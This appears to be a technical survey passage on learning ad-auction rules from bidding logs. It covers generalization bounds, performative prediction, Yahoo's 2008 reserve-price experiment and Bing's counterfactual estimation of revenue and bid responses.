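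The proof then bounds the gap between a behaviour model's average prediction error on the log and its long-run average error, for all candidate models at once. It cuts the log into blocks, keeps every other block, and treats the kept blocks as nearly independent. Longer blocks make this approximation more accurate but leave fewer blocks to use. The gap shrinks to zero as the log grows, so with enough data the model that predicts best on the log is close to the best candidate for predicting bids under the current rule.

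As stated, the assumption about reports is false in GSP. An advertiser never pays more per click than its bid, so a bid of $1.00 can't lead to a report of $2.00 per click. The justification given is that the stream of web users is very large and varied, but variety among users can't produce that report. Convergence doesn't require the assumption under the 2013 bell-curve model, which gives every move between bids a positive probability. The bids can then jump to any combination in one step and produce any report that the combination allows.

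The assumption is harder to drop when learning the responses. In the two-bid example, three formulas fitted the log equally well because each bid always brought the same cost. If each bid sometimes led to every possible cost, including the one the new rule would charge, a long enough log would show which formula was right. Real logs have gaps of this kind wherever the current rule prevents an outcome that a new rule would allow. For example, a search engine with a reserve of $0.50 has no record of how advertisers react to clicks that cost $0.30.

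### Two sources of error

*Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning* covers the whole procedure. The platform fits a behaviour model M̂ to T₁ periods of bids and reports, simulates bids under each rule using T₂ periods of searches and clicks, and picks the rule â with the lowest average loss. The loss (minus revenue or minus welfare) lies between −K and 0. The best rule, a\*, has the lowest long-run loss when bidders follow their true behaviour, M\*. Writing R(a, M) for the long-run loss of rule a when bidders behave as in M, and R̂(a) for its simulated average, the authors prove that

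R(â, M\*) − R(a\*, M\*) ≤ 2KC × ‖M\* − M̂‖ + 2 × (largest gap between R(a, M̂) and R̂(a) over all a).

The left side is what the platform loses by using â instead of a\*. On the right, the behaviour-learning error ‖M\* − M̂‖ measures how wrong the model of bidders is. The mechanism-learning error, the gap in brackets, measures how far a finite simulation can differ from the model's long-run average.

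The bound follows from comparing â with a\* in steps. Replacing real bidders with modelled ones changes the loss of â by at most KC × ‖M\* − M̂‖. Replacing the model's long-run average with the simulated one changes it by at most the largest gap. The platform chose â because it did best in the simulation, so its simulated loss is no higher than that of a\*. Going back from the simulation to real bidders changes the loss of a\* by at most the same two amounts.

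The constant C measures how much a small error in the transition probabilities can distort the long-run distribution of bids, and it is large when bidders are slow to change their bids. Suppose the model overstates the two-bid bidder's chance of moving down by 0.01. For the quick bidder, this chance rises from 0.25 to 0.26, and the predicted share of high bids falls from 66.7% to 65.8%. For the slow bidder, it rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and the predicted share falls to 50%. A market where most advertisers rarely change their bids is therefore the hardest to model accurately enough, and its log also contains the fewest changes to learn from.

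### How much bidding data the model needs

The 2014 theorem is about average prediction errors, which give most weight to situations that are common under the current rule. A new rule may make rare situations common, so the 2015 analysis uses a stricter measure, the largest error in the transition probabilities after any combination of bids and reports.

It bounds this error for both of the 2013 estimates. If advertisers follow the bell-curve formula with some set of weights, the fitted weights approach the true ones, and the probability of an error larger than ε falls exponentially as T₁ grows. The same holds for the counting estimate, whatever the shape of the response. If the response doesn't follow the bell curve, the bound for the bell-curve estimate doesn't apply, and more data will only bring the fit closer to the best-fitting bell curve, which is still wrong.

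Exponential convergence sounds fast, but the constants spoil it. The bound for counting applies only when

T₁ > 2N₀(B + 1) ÷ (B × H × p × C₂ × ε).

Here B is the number of combinations of bids, H the number of combinations of reports, N₀ a number of periods after which any state can follow any other, p the smallest probability of such a transition, and C₂ a constant with no stated value. There are B²H states, so p can't exceed 1/(B²H), and the minimum length is at least 2N₀B(B + 1) ÷ (C₂ε). For two advertisers with 20 possible bids each, B is 400. Even if N₀ and C₂ are both 1, an error ε of 0.1 requires about 3.2 million periods, or nearly 8,800 years of daily bids. With ten advertisers, B is about 10¹³ and the minimum exceeds 10²⁷ periods.

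The bell-curve bound contains the same smallest probability p, so it is also weak if some combinations of bids are very rare, as they will be with ten advertisers. If each advertiser's rarest bid is a hundred times less common than its average bid, and their bids are independent, the rarest combination is 10²⁰ times less common than the average one.

Part of the problem is that the proof treats all the bids together as one object. In the model, each advertiser reacts only to its own bid and report, so the platform can fit ten small tables, one per advertiser, and multiply the probabilities. The error in the product is at most the sum of the ten separate errors. A theorem that used this bound would require far less data to fit the model, although C would still depend on how quickly the whole market settles.

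No amount of data removes the assumption that M\* is the same under every rule. *Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning* justifies it by saying that advertisers can't see the mechanism and react only to their reports. The paper also says that its model includes best-response bidders, and hence equilibrium, as a special case, but this is true only if the report reveals everything about the rule that affects the best response. In the earlier example, advertiser A values a click at $2.00 and bids $1.40. If the platform introduces a reserve of $1.80, A's best response is to bid $1.80. If the reserve is $2.50, A's best response is to stay out. In both cases A's report shows no impressions at the $1.40 bid, so a model that uses only bids and reports must predict the same reaction to both reserves.

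### Why similar rules must share simulated bids

To save time, He and colleagues let rules within a distance δ of each other share one series of simulated bids. The 2015 proof depends on this shortcut. A platform that runs a fresh simulation for each rule has no guarantee if there are infinitely many candidate rules, as with any continuous reserve price.

The reason is that a simulation can be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose a bidder ignores its reports and bids high or low with equal probability in every period, so that all rules face the same distribution of bids. A simulation of ten periods has one chance in 1,024 of showing only high bids. If the platform simulates 10,000 nearly identical rules independently, about ten will show only high bids, and the search will choose one of those. Longer simulations make such accidents rarer, but among infinitely many independent simulations of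 any finite length, some will be badly off with probability one. When neighbouring rules share the same simulated bids, the same accidents affect them all, so only a limited number of independent accidents can happen.

The example rules out fresh, independent simulations, but it doesn't show that δ-sharing is the only remedy. If a simulator used the same random numbers for every rule, this bidder would make the same bids each time, and no rule would look better by chance. Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the theorem, acknowledge that it relies heavily on δ-sharing and may not explain other algorithms.

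The nested covering number is used to count how many independent accidents are possible. An ordinary covering number is the number of candidates needed to represent all the others, up to a small difference in average loss on a common sample. Auction rules have no common sample, because each rule has its own bids. The rules are therefore first divided into groups that lead to almost the same long-run distribution of bids, so that one simulated series can serve a whole group. Representatives are then counted within each group in the usual way.

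This requires the long-run distribution of bids to change gradually with the rule. If c is the fastest rate at which it can change, δ must be smaller than ε/(Kc). The condition fails in the paper's own application of the theorem, a reserve price with a finite list of possible bids. Raising the reserve from $1.00 to $1.01 excludes every ad with a bid of $1.00, whoever is searching. Those advertisers then see zero impressions in their reports, and if they react, the distribution of bids jumps. The paper's remedy for jumps is to let two rules share bids only if simulations show that their long-run distributions are similar. This restores the guarantee, but the platform then has to simulate every rule it examines, so sharing no longer saves any time.

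### The total bound, and reserve prices in GSP

Adding the two errors gives the complete guarantee. Its form depends on how fast the link between distant bids fades. If it fades like 1/m³ for bids m periods apart, one version of the bound is

P(loss from using â is at least ε) ≤ O(e^(−T₁)) + O(N × (N′ × e^(−√T₂) + 1/T₂)),

where N is the number of groups of rules and N′ the number of representatives needed within a group. As both samples grow, the right side goes to zero, provided that N′ grows slowly enough. The authors conclude that a platform needs more data on web users than on bidders, because the terms with T₂ shrink more slowly. That compares only the rates. With the constants in the counting bound, a real search engine would run out of bidding data first.

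*Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning* applies the bound to a GSP auction with two positions and a separate reserve price for each query. Since the number of groups doesn't depend on the amount of data, the remaining task is to bound N′. The authors show that

N′ ≤ (eT₂K/ε′)^(16Bd), for T₂ > 4Bd,

where ε′ is the tolerated difference in average loss and d, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible the set of pricing rules is. If the platform sets each reserve freely, d is the number of queries.

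B again makes the numbers useless. For one query, ten advertisers and 20 possible bids, the formula applies only beyond 4 × 10¹³ periods. A direct count gives a much better result. Suppose the possible bids are $0.10, $0.20 and so on up to $2.00. Moving the reserve within the gap between two neighbouring bid levels excludes nobody and changes the price of at most one ad. About 100 reserves are therefore enough to represent all the others to within one cent per search, however long the series. So choosing the reserve is not the hard part of this problem, because a platform with a correct model of bidders can compare reserves with a moderate amount of simulation.

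### Beyond search advertising

Liu and colleagues intended their research programme for any platform whose participants react to its rules, including crowdsourcing sites and app stores. In crowdsourcing, workers take the place of bidders. *Agent Behavior Prediction and Its Generalization Analysis* describes workers choosing what skills to claim, when to be available, what minimum pay to ask for and how carefully to work, then receiving figures on their tasks, ratings and earnings. The platform could use a model of their reactions to improve how it assigns tasks. In an app store, developers describe, price and upgrade their apps, and the store reports views, installations, ratings and revenue. The store would tune how it ranks apps and divides revenue.

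Neither paper reports an experiment in these settings, and the model fits them less well than it fits search ads. A bid is one number that an advertiser can change back the next day, whereas an app upgrade lasts and the app's reviews accumulate. The developer's next decision therefore depends on more than its latest action and report.

The programme left several questions open. Revenue changes abruptly when ads trade places, so Liu and colleagues asked for a smoother objective that would make the search for a rule efficient. They also asked what happens when bidders are themselves learning, so that no fixed table describes their behaviour, and which notion of equilibrium suits a market where the rule and the bidders' habits both evolve. They conceded that a log may not be comprehensive enough to yield a model valid for any new mechanism. In that case, they suggested, the platform should try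 rules in the live system and learn from the responses. They said nobody had yet formally attempted this within the programme.

### Retraining on the response

A separate line of research studies what happens when a platform simply deploys a rule, collects the new data and learns again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If θ is the model the bank uses and D(θ) the distribution of data that results, the performative risk of θ is

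PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data drawn from D(θ).

This is the bi-level objective again, with θ replacing the auction rule and D(θ) replacing the bids and searches that follow from the rule. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

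They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data do not react too strongly to the model. The reaction is weak enough if σ < γ/β, where σ is the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in θ, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is its smoothness constant. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining can jump back and forth forever. If the loss is strongly convex and also changes at a bounded rate with the data, every stable model is within a distance proportional to σ/γ of every optimal one.

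These conditions may suit a model that predicts clicks, but they don't suit a price. In the first-price auction with two bidders, the lowest bid under a reserve r is r itself. On a log of such bids, a lower reserve would earn the same revenue and a higher one would only lose sales, so a platform that retrains on its log has no reason to change its reserve. Every reserve is therefore stable, including the best one, 0.5, and one of 0.9, which earns less than half as much. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of the field, distinguishes learning from existing data from steering people towards different behaviour. The whole gain from the reserve of 0.5 comes from steering, so retraining on logged bids can't measure it.

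Advertisers also take time to react, whereas D(θ) depends only on the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next distribution of data depend on both the model and the previous distribution. In one of its examples, each model has its own Markov chain, as each auction rule does in the 2015 theorem. The paper measures a model by its loss after the population has settled, which corresponds to R(a, M\*). Retraining still converges, but under the stricter condition σ(1 + β/γ) < 1. When β and γ are equal, σ must be below ½ instead of 1.

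Brown and colleagues also study a version in which the institution waits for people to adjust before it retrains. They simulated loan applicants in three groups that reacted at different speeds. For weak and moderate reactions, waiting reduced the number of retraining rounds but took longer overall. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to check in practice that a fixed response function exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Their approach avoids predicting behaviour under an untried rule, because the institution observes the response to each model it deploys, but real people have to live with the bad models along the way.

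*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) loosens the assumptions about how the data respond, allowing them to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. Its goal is still stability, meaning that no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that appeared. A platform that always used a zero reserve in the first-price example would meet this standard. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the version with memory as a Markov decision process, in which the current data distribution is the state and deploying a model is the action. In that formulation, the goal is to minimise long-term loss. The survey argues that specialised algorithms can be more efficient here than general reinforcement learning, because each deployment yields a sample of data that also helps to evaluate other models.

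Accurate predictions after deployment also don't establish that a learned rule can be trusted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence outcomes and whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes, and examines whether such predictors are valuable. A search engine could likewise forecast its revenue correctly while using a poor reserve price.

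### Equilibrium in place of a fitted model

Hartline and Taggart (2016), in *Sample Complexity for Non-truthful Mechanisms*, also choose an auction from logged bids, but they assume that bidders are in equilibrium both before and after the auction changes, so they don't need to learn how bidders revise their bids. Equilibrium is hard to compute when bidders have different value distributions, so they design a family of auctions in which it is easy to compute.

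The trick is to compare each bid only with other bids from the same kind of bidder. The platform ranks a new bid among a sample of these, replaces it with a number assigned to that rank, and gives the item to the bidder with the highest number. Suppose a weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, a strong bidder's is uniform between 0 and 1.5, and the platform samples one other bid for each. To maximise welfare, it assigns to each rank the average value of a bidder with that rank:

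| | Bid above the sampled bid | Bid below the sampled bid |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bidder | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Strong bidder | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The weak bidder wins only if it beats its sample and the strong one does not. If winners pay their bids, the weak bidder's equilibrium bid is v/2, as in the textbook auction against an identical rival, and the strong bidder's is v²/(3 + 2v). The weak bidder bids up to 0.50 and the strong one only up to 0.375, but this does no harm because the platform never compares the two bids directly. Expected welfare is 0.79, which is 92% of the 0.86 the platform could achieve if it knew both values. Larger samples bring welfare closer to that maximum.

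Within each group, higher values lead to higher bids, so the platform can rank bidders correctly without working out how much they shade their bids. It also needs the average value at each rank, which it can estimate from equilibrium bids. For revenue, it uses a different number in place of that average. Hartline and Taggart prove that the amount of data required grows only polynomially with the number of bidders n, whereas the number of bid combinations in the 2015 theorem grows exponentially. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound for designing the auction is of order n²⁸ε⁻²⁰p⁻² for an error of ε and a failure probability of p. They call such polynomials "clearly impractical", and with ten bidders and both ε and p set to 0.1, the bound is about 10⁵⁰ samples.

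Hartline and Taggart's theorem covers auctions in which winners pay their bids, all bidders pay their bids, or payments make bidding truthful. It does not cover GSP. It also treats each bidder as a fresh draw from its group, but a search engine deals with the same advertisers every day, and they may plan against the learner. The platform must take its ranking samples from bids made under the new auction. Those bids exist only once bidders have adjusted, and Hartline and Taggart do not model how bidders adjust. *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025) examines a way to spare bidders this adjustment, in which a mediator recommends bids that each bidder has an incentive to follow. Fu and Lin study how many samples the mediator needs to learn such recommendations when it doesn't know the distribution of bidders' values.

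## Yahoo: reserve prices from an equilibrium model, tested on live auctions

In 2008 Yahoo tried to increase revenue by raising the reserve prices in its live auctions for several hundred thousand search keywords. It derived the new reserves from a model that assumed advertisers were in equilibrium under the old reserves and would reach another equilibrium under the new ones. Unlike the Microsoft researchers later, Yahoo did not fit a model of how advertisers revise their bids. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) reported the results in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* and knew of no earlier paper that had put the theory of optimal auctions directly into practice.

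Until then, the reserve had been 10 cents per click for every keyword. Yahoo had set it by trial, raising it from 1 cent in 1998 to 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents in 2003. It was unclear whether a better reserve would raise revenue much. Economists studying timber, real estate and other auctions had repeatedly estimated optimal reserves far above the ones sellers used, so either the sellers were giving up a lot of money or reserves had little effect on revenue.

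### Myerson's reserve price

Roger Myerson worked out the optimal auction for a single item in 1981. Suppose each bidder's value v is an independent draw from a distribution F with density f. The virtual value of a bidder is

ψ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) ÷ f(v).

The subtracted term reflects what the seller gives up to bidders with higher values, because a price low enough for a bidder with value v is also available to everyone who would have paid more. Myerson showed that the seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner if a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing. The seller should therefore refuse to sell to a bidder whose virtual value is negative. If all bidders share the same distribution and ψ rises with v, a second-price auction does this when its reserve price r\* satisfies ψ(r\*) = 0.

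For values uniform between 0 and 1, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so ψ(v) = 2v − 1 and r\* = ½. This is the reserve that earned the most in the earlier example with two bidders, and it would still be ½ with two hundred. A small increase in the reserve changes revenue only when all of a bidder's rivals have values below r. In that case the bidder pays the increase if its value is above r, which has probability 1 − F(r). If its value is only just above r, the increase drives it out and the seller loses a sale worth r. The net gain is proportional to

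1 − F(r) − r × f(r),

which is zero exactly where ψ(r) is zero. Extra rivals make the whole situation rarer, but they scale the gain and the loss by the same factor.

The number of bidders does affect how much a good reserve raises revenue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz calculate that with six bidders instead of two, the gain from a reserve of ½ in the earlier example shrinks from 25% to 0.3%. In a GSP auction where each position draws 70% of the clicks of the one above, the gain is 375% with two bidders and still 45% with six. With two bidders and no reserve, the lower bidder gets 0.7 clicks for free, so the two compete only for the remaining 0.3. A reserve makes both pay for all their clicks.

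### How a reserve reaches the top position

Most of the extra revenue in GSP comes from advertisers who bid well above the reserve. Edelman and Schwarz derive this in *Optimal Auction Design and Equilibrium Selection in Sponsored Search Auctions* from an equilibrium in which each advertiser below the top bids the amount that makes it indifferent between its own position and the one above.

For example, three advertisers with equal quality scores might hold positions that draw 100, 70 and 49 clicks. The advertiser in the lowest position values a click at 60 cents and pays the reserve of 10 cents, so it gains 49 × $0.50 = $24.50. It would gain the same from the middle position at 25 cents per click, so it bids 25 cents. If the reserve rises to 20 cents, its current position is worth less to it, so it raises its bid to 32 cents. The middle advertiser then pays 7 cents more per click and raises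 its bid too.

| Position | Clicks | Rise in price per click | Rise in total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 4.9¢ | $4.90 |
| Middle | 70 | 7¢ | $4.90 |
| Bottom | 49 | 10¢ | $4.90 |

Each advertiser pays $4.90 more, regardless of how much the top two value a click. Edelman and Schwarz prove that the increase is the same for every advertiser if nobody drops out. An analyst who replayed the old bids would find only the $4.90 from the bottom position and miss the other two thirds of the gain.

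The calculation uses the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest revenue, which Lahaie and Pennock had chosen as a cautious lower bound. Edelman and Schwarz argue that this equilibrium is also the realistic one. With the optimal reserve price, any other symmetric equilibrium would produce more revenue on average than the best possible auction could raise from advertisers who don't initially know one another's values. Repeated bidding among such advertisers therefore could not lead to any of those other equilibria.

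### Working back from bids to values

To find r\* for a keyword, Yahoo needed the distribution of advertisers' values, but it had only their bids. The equilibrium formula can be solved for an advertiser's value given its bid. If an advertiser bids 25 cents per click, pays 10 cents, and would get 49 clicks in its own position and 70 in the one above, its value must be 60 cents per click. The 2013 Microsoft experiment took an advertiser's largest bid as its value, which would give 25 cents here.

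Yahoo did not invert single bids in this way. It matched averages:

1. For each keyword, it recorded the average number of bidders, the average bid and the standard deviation of bids over several weeks. It left out the highest bid, because in theory any high enough bid by the top advertiser leads to the same outcome.
2. It assumed that values follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long tail of high values.
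3. It tried many combinations of mean, standard deviation and number of potential bidders. For each, it drew several hundred sets of values and computed the equilibrium bids under the 10-cent reserve.
4. It kept the combination whose simulated bids best matched the three recorded figures, and solved ψ(r\*) = 0 for that distribution.

The last formula does not include the number of potential bidders, but the estimate depends on it because advertisers with values below 10 cents never appeared in the data. The median r\* was 20 cents. A tenth of keywords had an r\* of 9 cents or less, and a tenth had one of 72 cents or more.

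The model behind these figures was simplified in several ways. It ranked ads by bid alone, as if all were equally likely to attract a click, and it used the same curve for every keyword to describe how clicks decline with position. The inferred values depend heavily on that curve. If the advertiser's position in the example drew 60% as many clicks as the one above, instead of 70%, the 25-cent bid would imply a value of 47.5 cents instead of 60.

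The model also did not account for advertisers lowering their bids to get a lower reserve later. They had enough information to try this, because a February 2008 Yahoo announcement, quoted in TheDomains' *Yahoo Reduced Some Bid Prices* (2008), listed the number of bidders and their bid amounts among the factors that would set the new minimum bids. Basing each advertiser's reserve only on other advertisers' bids would have removed the incentive, but Yahoo wanted everyone on a keyword to face the same reserve, apart from the adjustment for quality. Ostrovsky and Schwarz expected such bid reductions to have little effect where there were many bidders.

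### The test

Yahoo did not use r\* itself. It gave each keyword a random adjustment factor, which was 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 for most of them, and set

reserve = factor × r\* + (1 − factor) × 10 cents.

So a keyword with an r\* of 37 cents and a factor of 0.5 got a reserve of 23.5 cents. Yahoo then converted this into a separate reserve for each advertiser, lower for ads with high quality scores. In theory, setting the reserve below r\* in this way lost little revenue. For a simulated keyword with six bidders and an r\* of 37 cents, the halfway reserve earned 96% of the maximum revenue, compared with 86% for the old reserve. Setting the reserve too high by the same amount could lose much more. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that this may partly explain why sellers elsewhere set reserves below the theoretical optimum.

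The sample of 461,648 keywords excluded those with very few bidders or searches. Yahoo randomly assigned 438,632 to the new reserves and left 23,016 at 10 cents as a control group. It kept the control group small partly because a pilot had suggested that the new reserves would raise revenue, and Yahoo would forgo that gain on every control keyword. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June 2008 with 30 days in August. They skipped the weeks between, when Yahoo was phasing in the reserves and advertisers had grace periods before the new minimum applied to them. They estimated the effect as the change in the treatment group minus the change in the control group.

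### Revenue

Revenue per keyword rose by 12.85% relative to the control group, but the p-value was 0.09, and removing a single control keyword cut the figure to about 8%. Changes in search volume distorted this estimate. Searches for Mother's Day and the basketball playoffs fell sharply, while searches for the Beijing Olympics jumped. Ostrovsky and Schwarz therefore recalculated the change with each keyword's search volume held at its earlier level. The estimate fell to 2.7%, with a t-statistic of 4.73, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 3.8%. This estimate is better because the reserve prices did not cause the changes in search volume.

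| Keywords | Share of revenue | Effect on revenue | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.7% | 4.73 |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | 19% | −2.2% | −2.36 |
| At least 10 searches a day | 81% | +3.3% | 2.32 |
| r\* below 20¢ | 7% | −9.2% | −11.1 |
| r\* of 20¢ or more | 93% | +3.8% | 5.41 |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | 14% | +10.1% | 7.29 |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | 86% | +2.5% | 3.59 |

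The theory predicts the larger gain on keywords with few advertisers, but not the loss on keywords with a low r\*, which make up half the sample. Ostrovsky and Schwarz attribute the loss to simplifications, including the quality adjustment. If a keyword's reserve rose from 10 to 12 cents, an advertiser with a popular ad could still get a reserve below 10 cents, and such advertisers may also be willing to pay the most. They also suspect that advertisers bid carelessly on rarely searched keywords or that the estimates of values there were poor. The equilibrium model was good enough to find keywords where 10 cents was far too low, but not to make small corrections. Leaving the keywords with a low r\* at 10 cents would have added about 0.6 percentage points to the overall gain.

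The test also cannot show that Yahoo needed the model to get this gain. It compared the new reserves only with the old 10-cent reserve, not with a simpler change such as a flat 20 cents on every keyword, and the three adjustment factors produced no systematic differences. Yahoo used the equilibrium assumption both to infer values from old bids and to choose the new reserves, so a rise in revenue supports the two steps together without showing that either is accurate.

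In the *Yahoo! Q3 Earnings Call Transcript* (2008), Yahoo's president, Susan Decker, reported that US revenue per search had grown 11% in a year, and credited several initiatives, including extending the new reserves to the whole US market. That growth was not measured against a control group, so the 2.7% is a much safer guide to the reserves' effect. The journal version, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, again concludes that revenue increased substantially.

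### Separating the reserve from the reaction

Advertisers had several weeks to react before the August measurements began, and Yahoo prompted them to do so. DOM's *Yahoo! Scraps Minimum Keyword Bid* (2008) reproduces an April 2008 email in which Yahoo promised to notify advertisers whenever the status of one of their keywords was affected. In the Microsoft papers, by contrast, advertisers learn about a new rule only through their performance reports.

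The 2.7% combines the reserve's direct effect on the old bids with the effect of advertisers' responses. Pages in the treatment group showed on average 0.91 fewer ads, so many advertisers were priced out or chose to leave, and the rest must have paid enough extra to offset the lost revenue. But Ostrovsky and Schwarz do not report how bids changed. They could have separated the two effects by replaying the May and June bids under the new reserves and comparing the predicted revenue with the actual revenue in August. Data from the skipped weeks would have shown how fast advertisers adjusted.

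In a later experiment on display ads that did look at bids, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, Choi and Mela (2018) found that raising the reserve led advertisers to bid more. They explained this by advertisers wanting to reach a minimum number of impressions, a target that bidders in Myerson's model don't have. An equilibrium model can therefore predict the direction of the response correctly without including its cause, and may then fail under a different rule.

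Advertisers who bid on both treated and control keywords could also have biased the estimate in either direction. There were 19 treated keywords for every control keyword. If keywords were of similar size and advertisers moved 0.1% of their spending from treated to control keywords, control revenue would rise by about 1.9% and the measured effect would shrink by nearly two percentage points. Advertisers with fixed budgets might instead have cut their spending on control keywords to pay the higher prices on treated ones, which would inflate the estimate.

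### Advertisers and web users

The test covered only thirty days in August, so it can't show whether advertisers left later. In November 2008, Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Raising Minimum Bids for Search Ads?* described a forum thread in which some advertisers, tired of rising minimum bids, were moving half or all of their Yahoo budgets elsewhere. These are anecdotes from a self-selected group. But even a longer test might have missed advertisers who left Yahoo altogether, because they would disappear from both the treatment and control groups.

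The experiment did not measure advertisers' welfare either. Edelman and Schwarz simulated five advertisers with lognormal values and found that the optimal reserve greatly increases the search engine's revenue and slightly reduces total welfare. In the simulation, advertisers therefore lose slightly more than the search engine gains.

Raising reserve prices reduces the number of ads shown, and Yahoo's model assumed that users would click on each remaining ad just as often. A doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Sponsored Search Auctions and Online Platforms*, drops that assumption. If users find ads useful, they may click less on each ad when a page shows fewer of them, so admitting another bidder benefits the others and is a reason to lower the reserve. The dissertation calculates optimal reserves that account for this effect and tests them in a large field experiment on search ads. Revenue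 rose substantially, and users engaged more with the site.

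## Bing: measuring advertisers' response with small random changes

Yahoo changed its reserve prices once, by a large amount, and measured the combined effect of the new prices and the advertisers' reactions. Researchers working on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, looked for a way to use small random changes to the live auction to calculate the two effects separately. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) first estimated what another setting would have earned if nobody had changed a bid, and checked this method on millions of live pages. They then gave formulas for calculating the change in bids, but no data for that step.

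### Estimating revenue at fixed bids

Bottou and colleagues choose the setting at random for each page and record the choice. They then give more weight to the pages whose setting the proposed rule would choose more often. This lets them do without a click model like the one He and colleagues used.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each page gets a low or a high reserve, and 1,000 pages earn $50 with the low reserve and $60 with the high one. To estimate the revenue of a rule that uses the high reserve 80% of the time, the analyst gives each high-reserve page a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 and each low-reserve page a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The estimate is (1.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $50) ÷ 2 = $58. In general, if page i had the setting mᵢ and earned zᵢ,

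estimated revenue per page = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ × p\*(mᵢ) ÷ p(mᵢ),

where p is the probability with which the platform chose that setting and p\* the probability under the proposed rule.

On Bing, the randomized setting was a multiplier on the reserve for the "mainline", the prominent ad positions above the search results. The multiplier averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. From 22 million pages served over five weeks, Bottou and colleagues estimated how higher or lower reserves would have changed clicks, revenue and the number of mainline ads. They also served a second group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the results closely matched the estimates. Compared with the normal system, the random reserves slightly increased the number of mainline ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue, so collecting the data cost Bing little.

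The method works poorly for settings that Bing rarely tried, because a few pages then get enormous weights and dominate the average. Bottou and colleagues drop those pages and calculate how much the omission could change the estimate. Collecting more pages reduces the uncertainty from sampling, but reducing the uncertainty from the dropped pages requires trying a wider range of settings.

They also considerably widened the range of reserves for which the estimates were accurate by weighting each page by the probability of its set of ads, instead of the probability of its exact multiplier. Users see the ads but not the reserve, so if every multiplier between 0.7 and 1.5 would have produced the same page, the clicks on it are evidence about all of those multipliers.

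The same technique can tune the exponent α that He and colleagues chose by simulation. Bottou and colleagues randomised both α and the mainline reserve on 12 million pages over four weeks, and estimated the results for separate groups of queries. They maximised the estimated value of the clicks to advertisers rather than revenue, with a limit on the average number of mainline ads. They chose this goal because it is less likely to lead to settings that simply raise prices and drive advertisers or users away. They report estimates for one group of queries, but no live test of the tuned settings.

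All these estimates assume that bids stay fixed. The second group of pages could not test that assumption, because an advertiser's bid applied to every group of pages. The close match confirms the weighting method, but it does not show what would happen if Bing lowered all its reserves by 18% and advertisers had time to react.

### Calculating how bids would change

To include the reaction, Bottou and colleagues assume that each active advertiser has found the bid that is best for it. Let Y be the clicks it expects from a bid b, Z the total it expects to pay, and V the value of a click to it. Its profit is V × Y − Z. At the best bid, a slightly higher one would add as much to its costs as to the value of its clicks:

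V × ∂Y/∂b = ∂Z/∂b.

If the platform can measure the two slopes, it can solve for V, which is the marginal cost divided by the marginal clicks. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) It can then find the new bid that restores the balance after a small change in the auction.

An example with one advertiser and one rival shows the whole calculation. Two positions draw 100 and 50 clicks per 1,000 searches, quality scores are equal, and the reserve r is $0.20. The rival's bid varies evenly between $0 and $1 from search to search. Averaging the GSP results over the rival's bids gives, for b of at least r,

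Y = 50 + 50b
Z = 50b² + 50r² + 50r − 50rb.

The advertiser bids $0.50. Raising the bid by one cent would bring 0.5 more clicks and cost $0.40 more, so a click must be worth $0.80 to the advertiser.

If the reserve rises by one cent, the lower position becomes more expensive, so moving up adds less to the advertiser's cost. The slope ∂Z/∂b falls from 40 to 39.5, while V × ∂Y/∂b remains 40. Each cent added to the bid raises ∂Z/∂b by 1, so the advertiser should raise its bid by half a cent.

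The platform's revenue from both bidders is 100b − 50b² + 50r. With the bid fixed, one more cent of reserve adds $0.50. The extra half cent in the bid adds another $0.25, so the fixed-bid estimate misses a third of the gain. For any small change in a setting θ, the total derivative of revenue R is

dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + Σₐ (∂R/∂bₐ) × (dbₐ/dθ).

The first term is the direct effect at fixed bids, and the sum is the indirect effect through the bids of all active advertisers a. When several advertisers respond, each one's best bid depends on the others' bids, so the platform has to solve a system of linear equations, one per advertiser.

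The platform can estimate all the slopes from random changes. It can multiply an advertiser's bid by a random number close to 1, then compare the clicks and costs on pages with high and low multipliers. If the multipliers follow a lognormal distribution, which Bing used for its reserves, the effect on clicks of raising the logarithm of the bid equals the slope of a line fitted to clicks against the logarithm of the multiplier.

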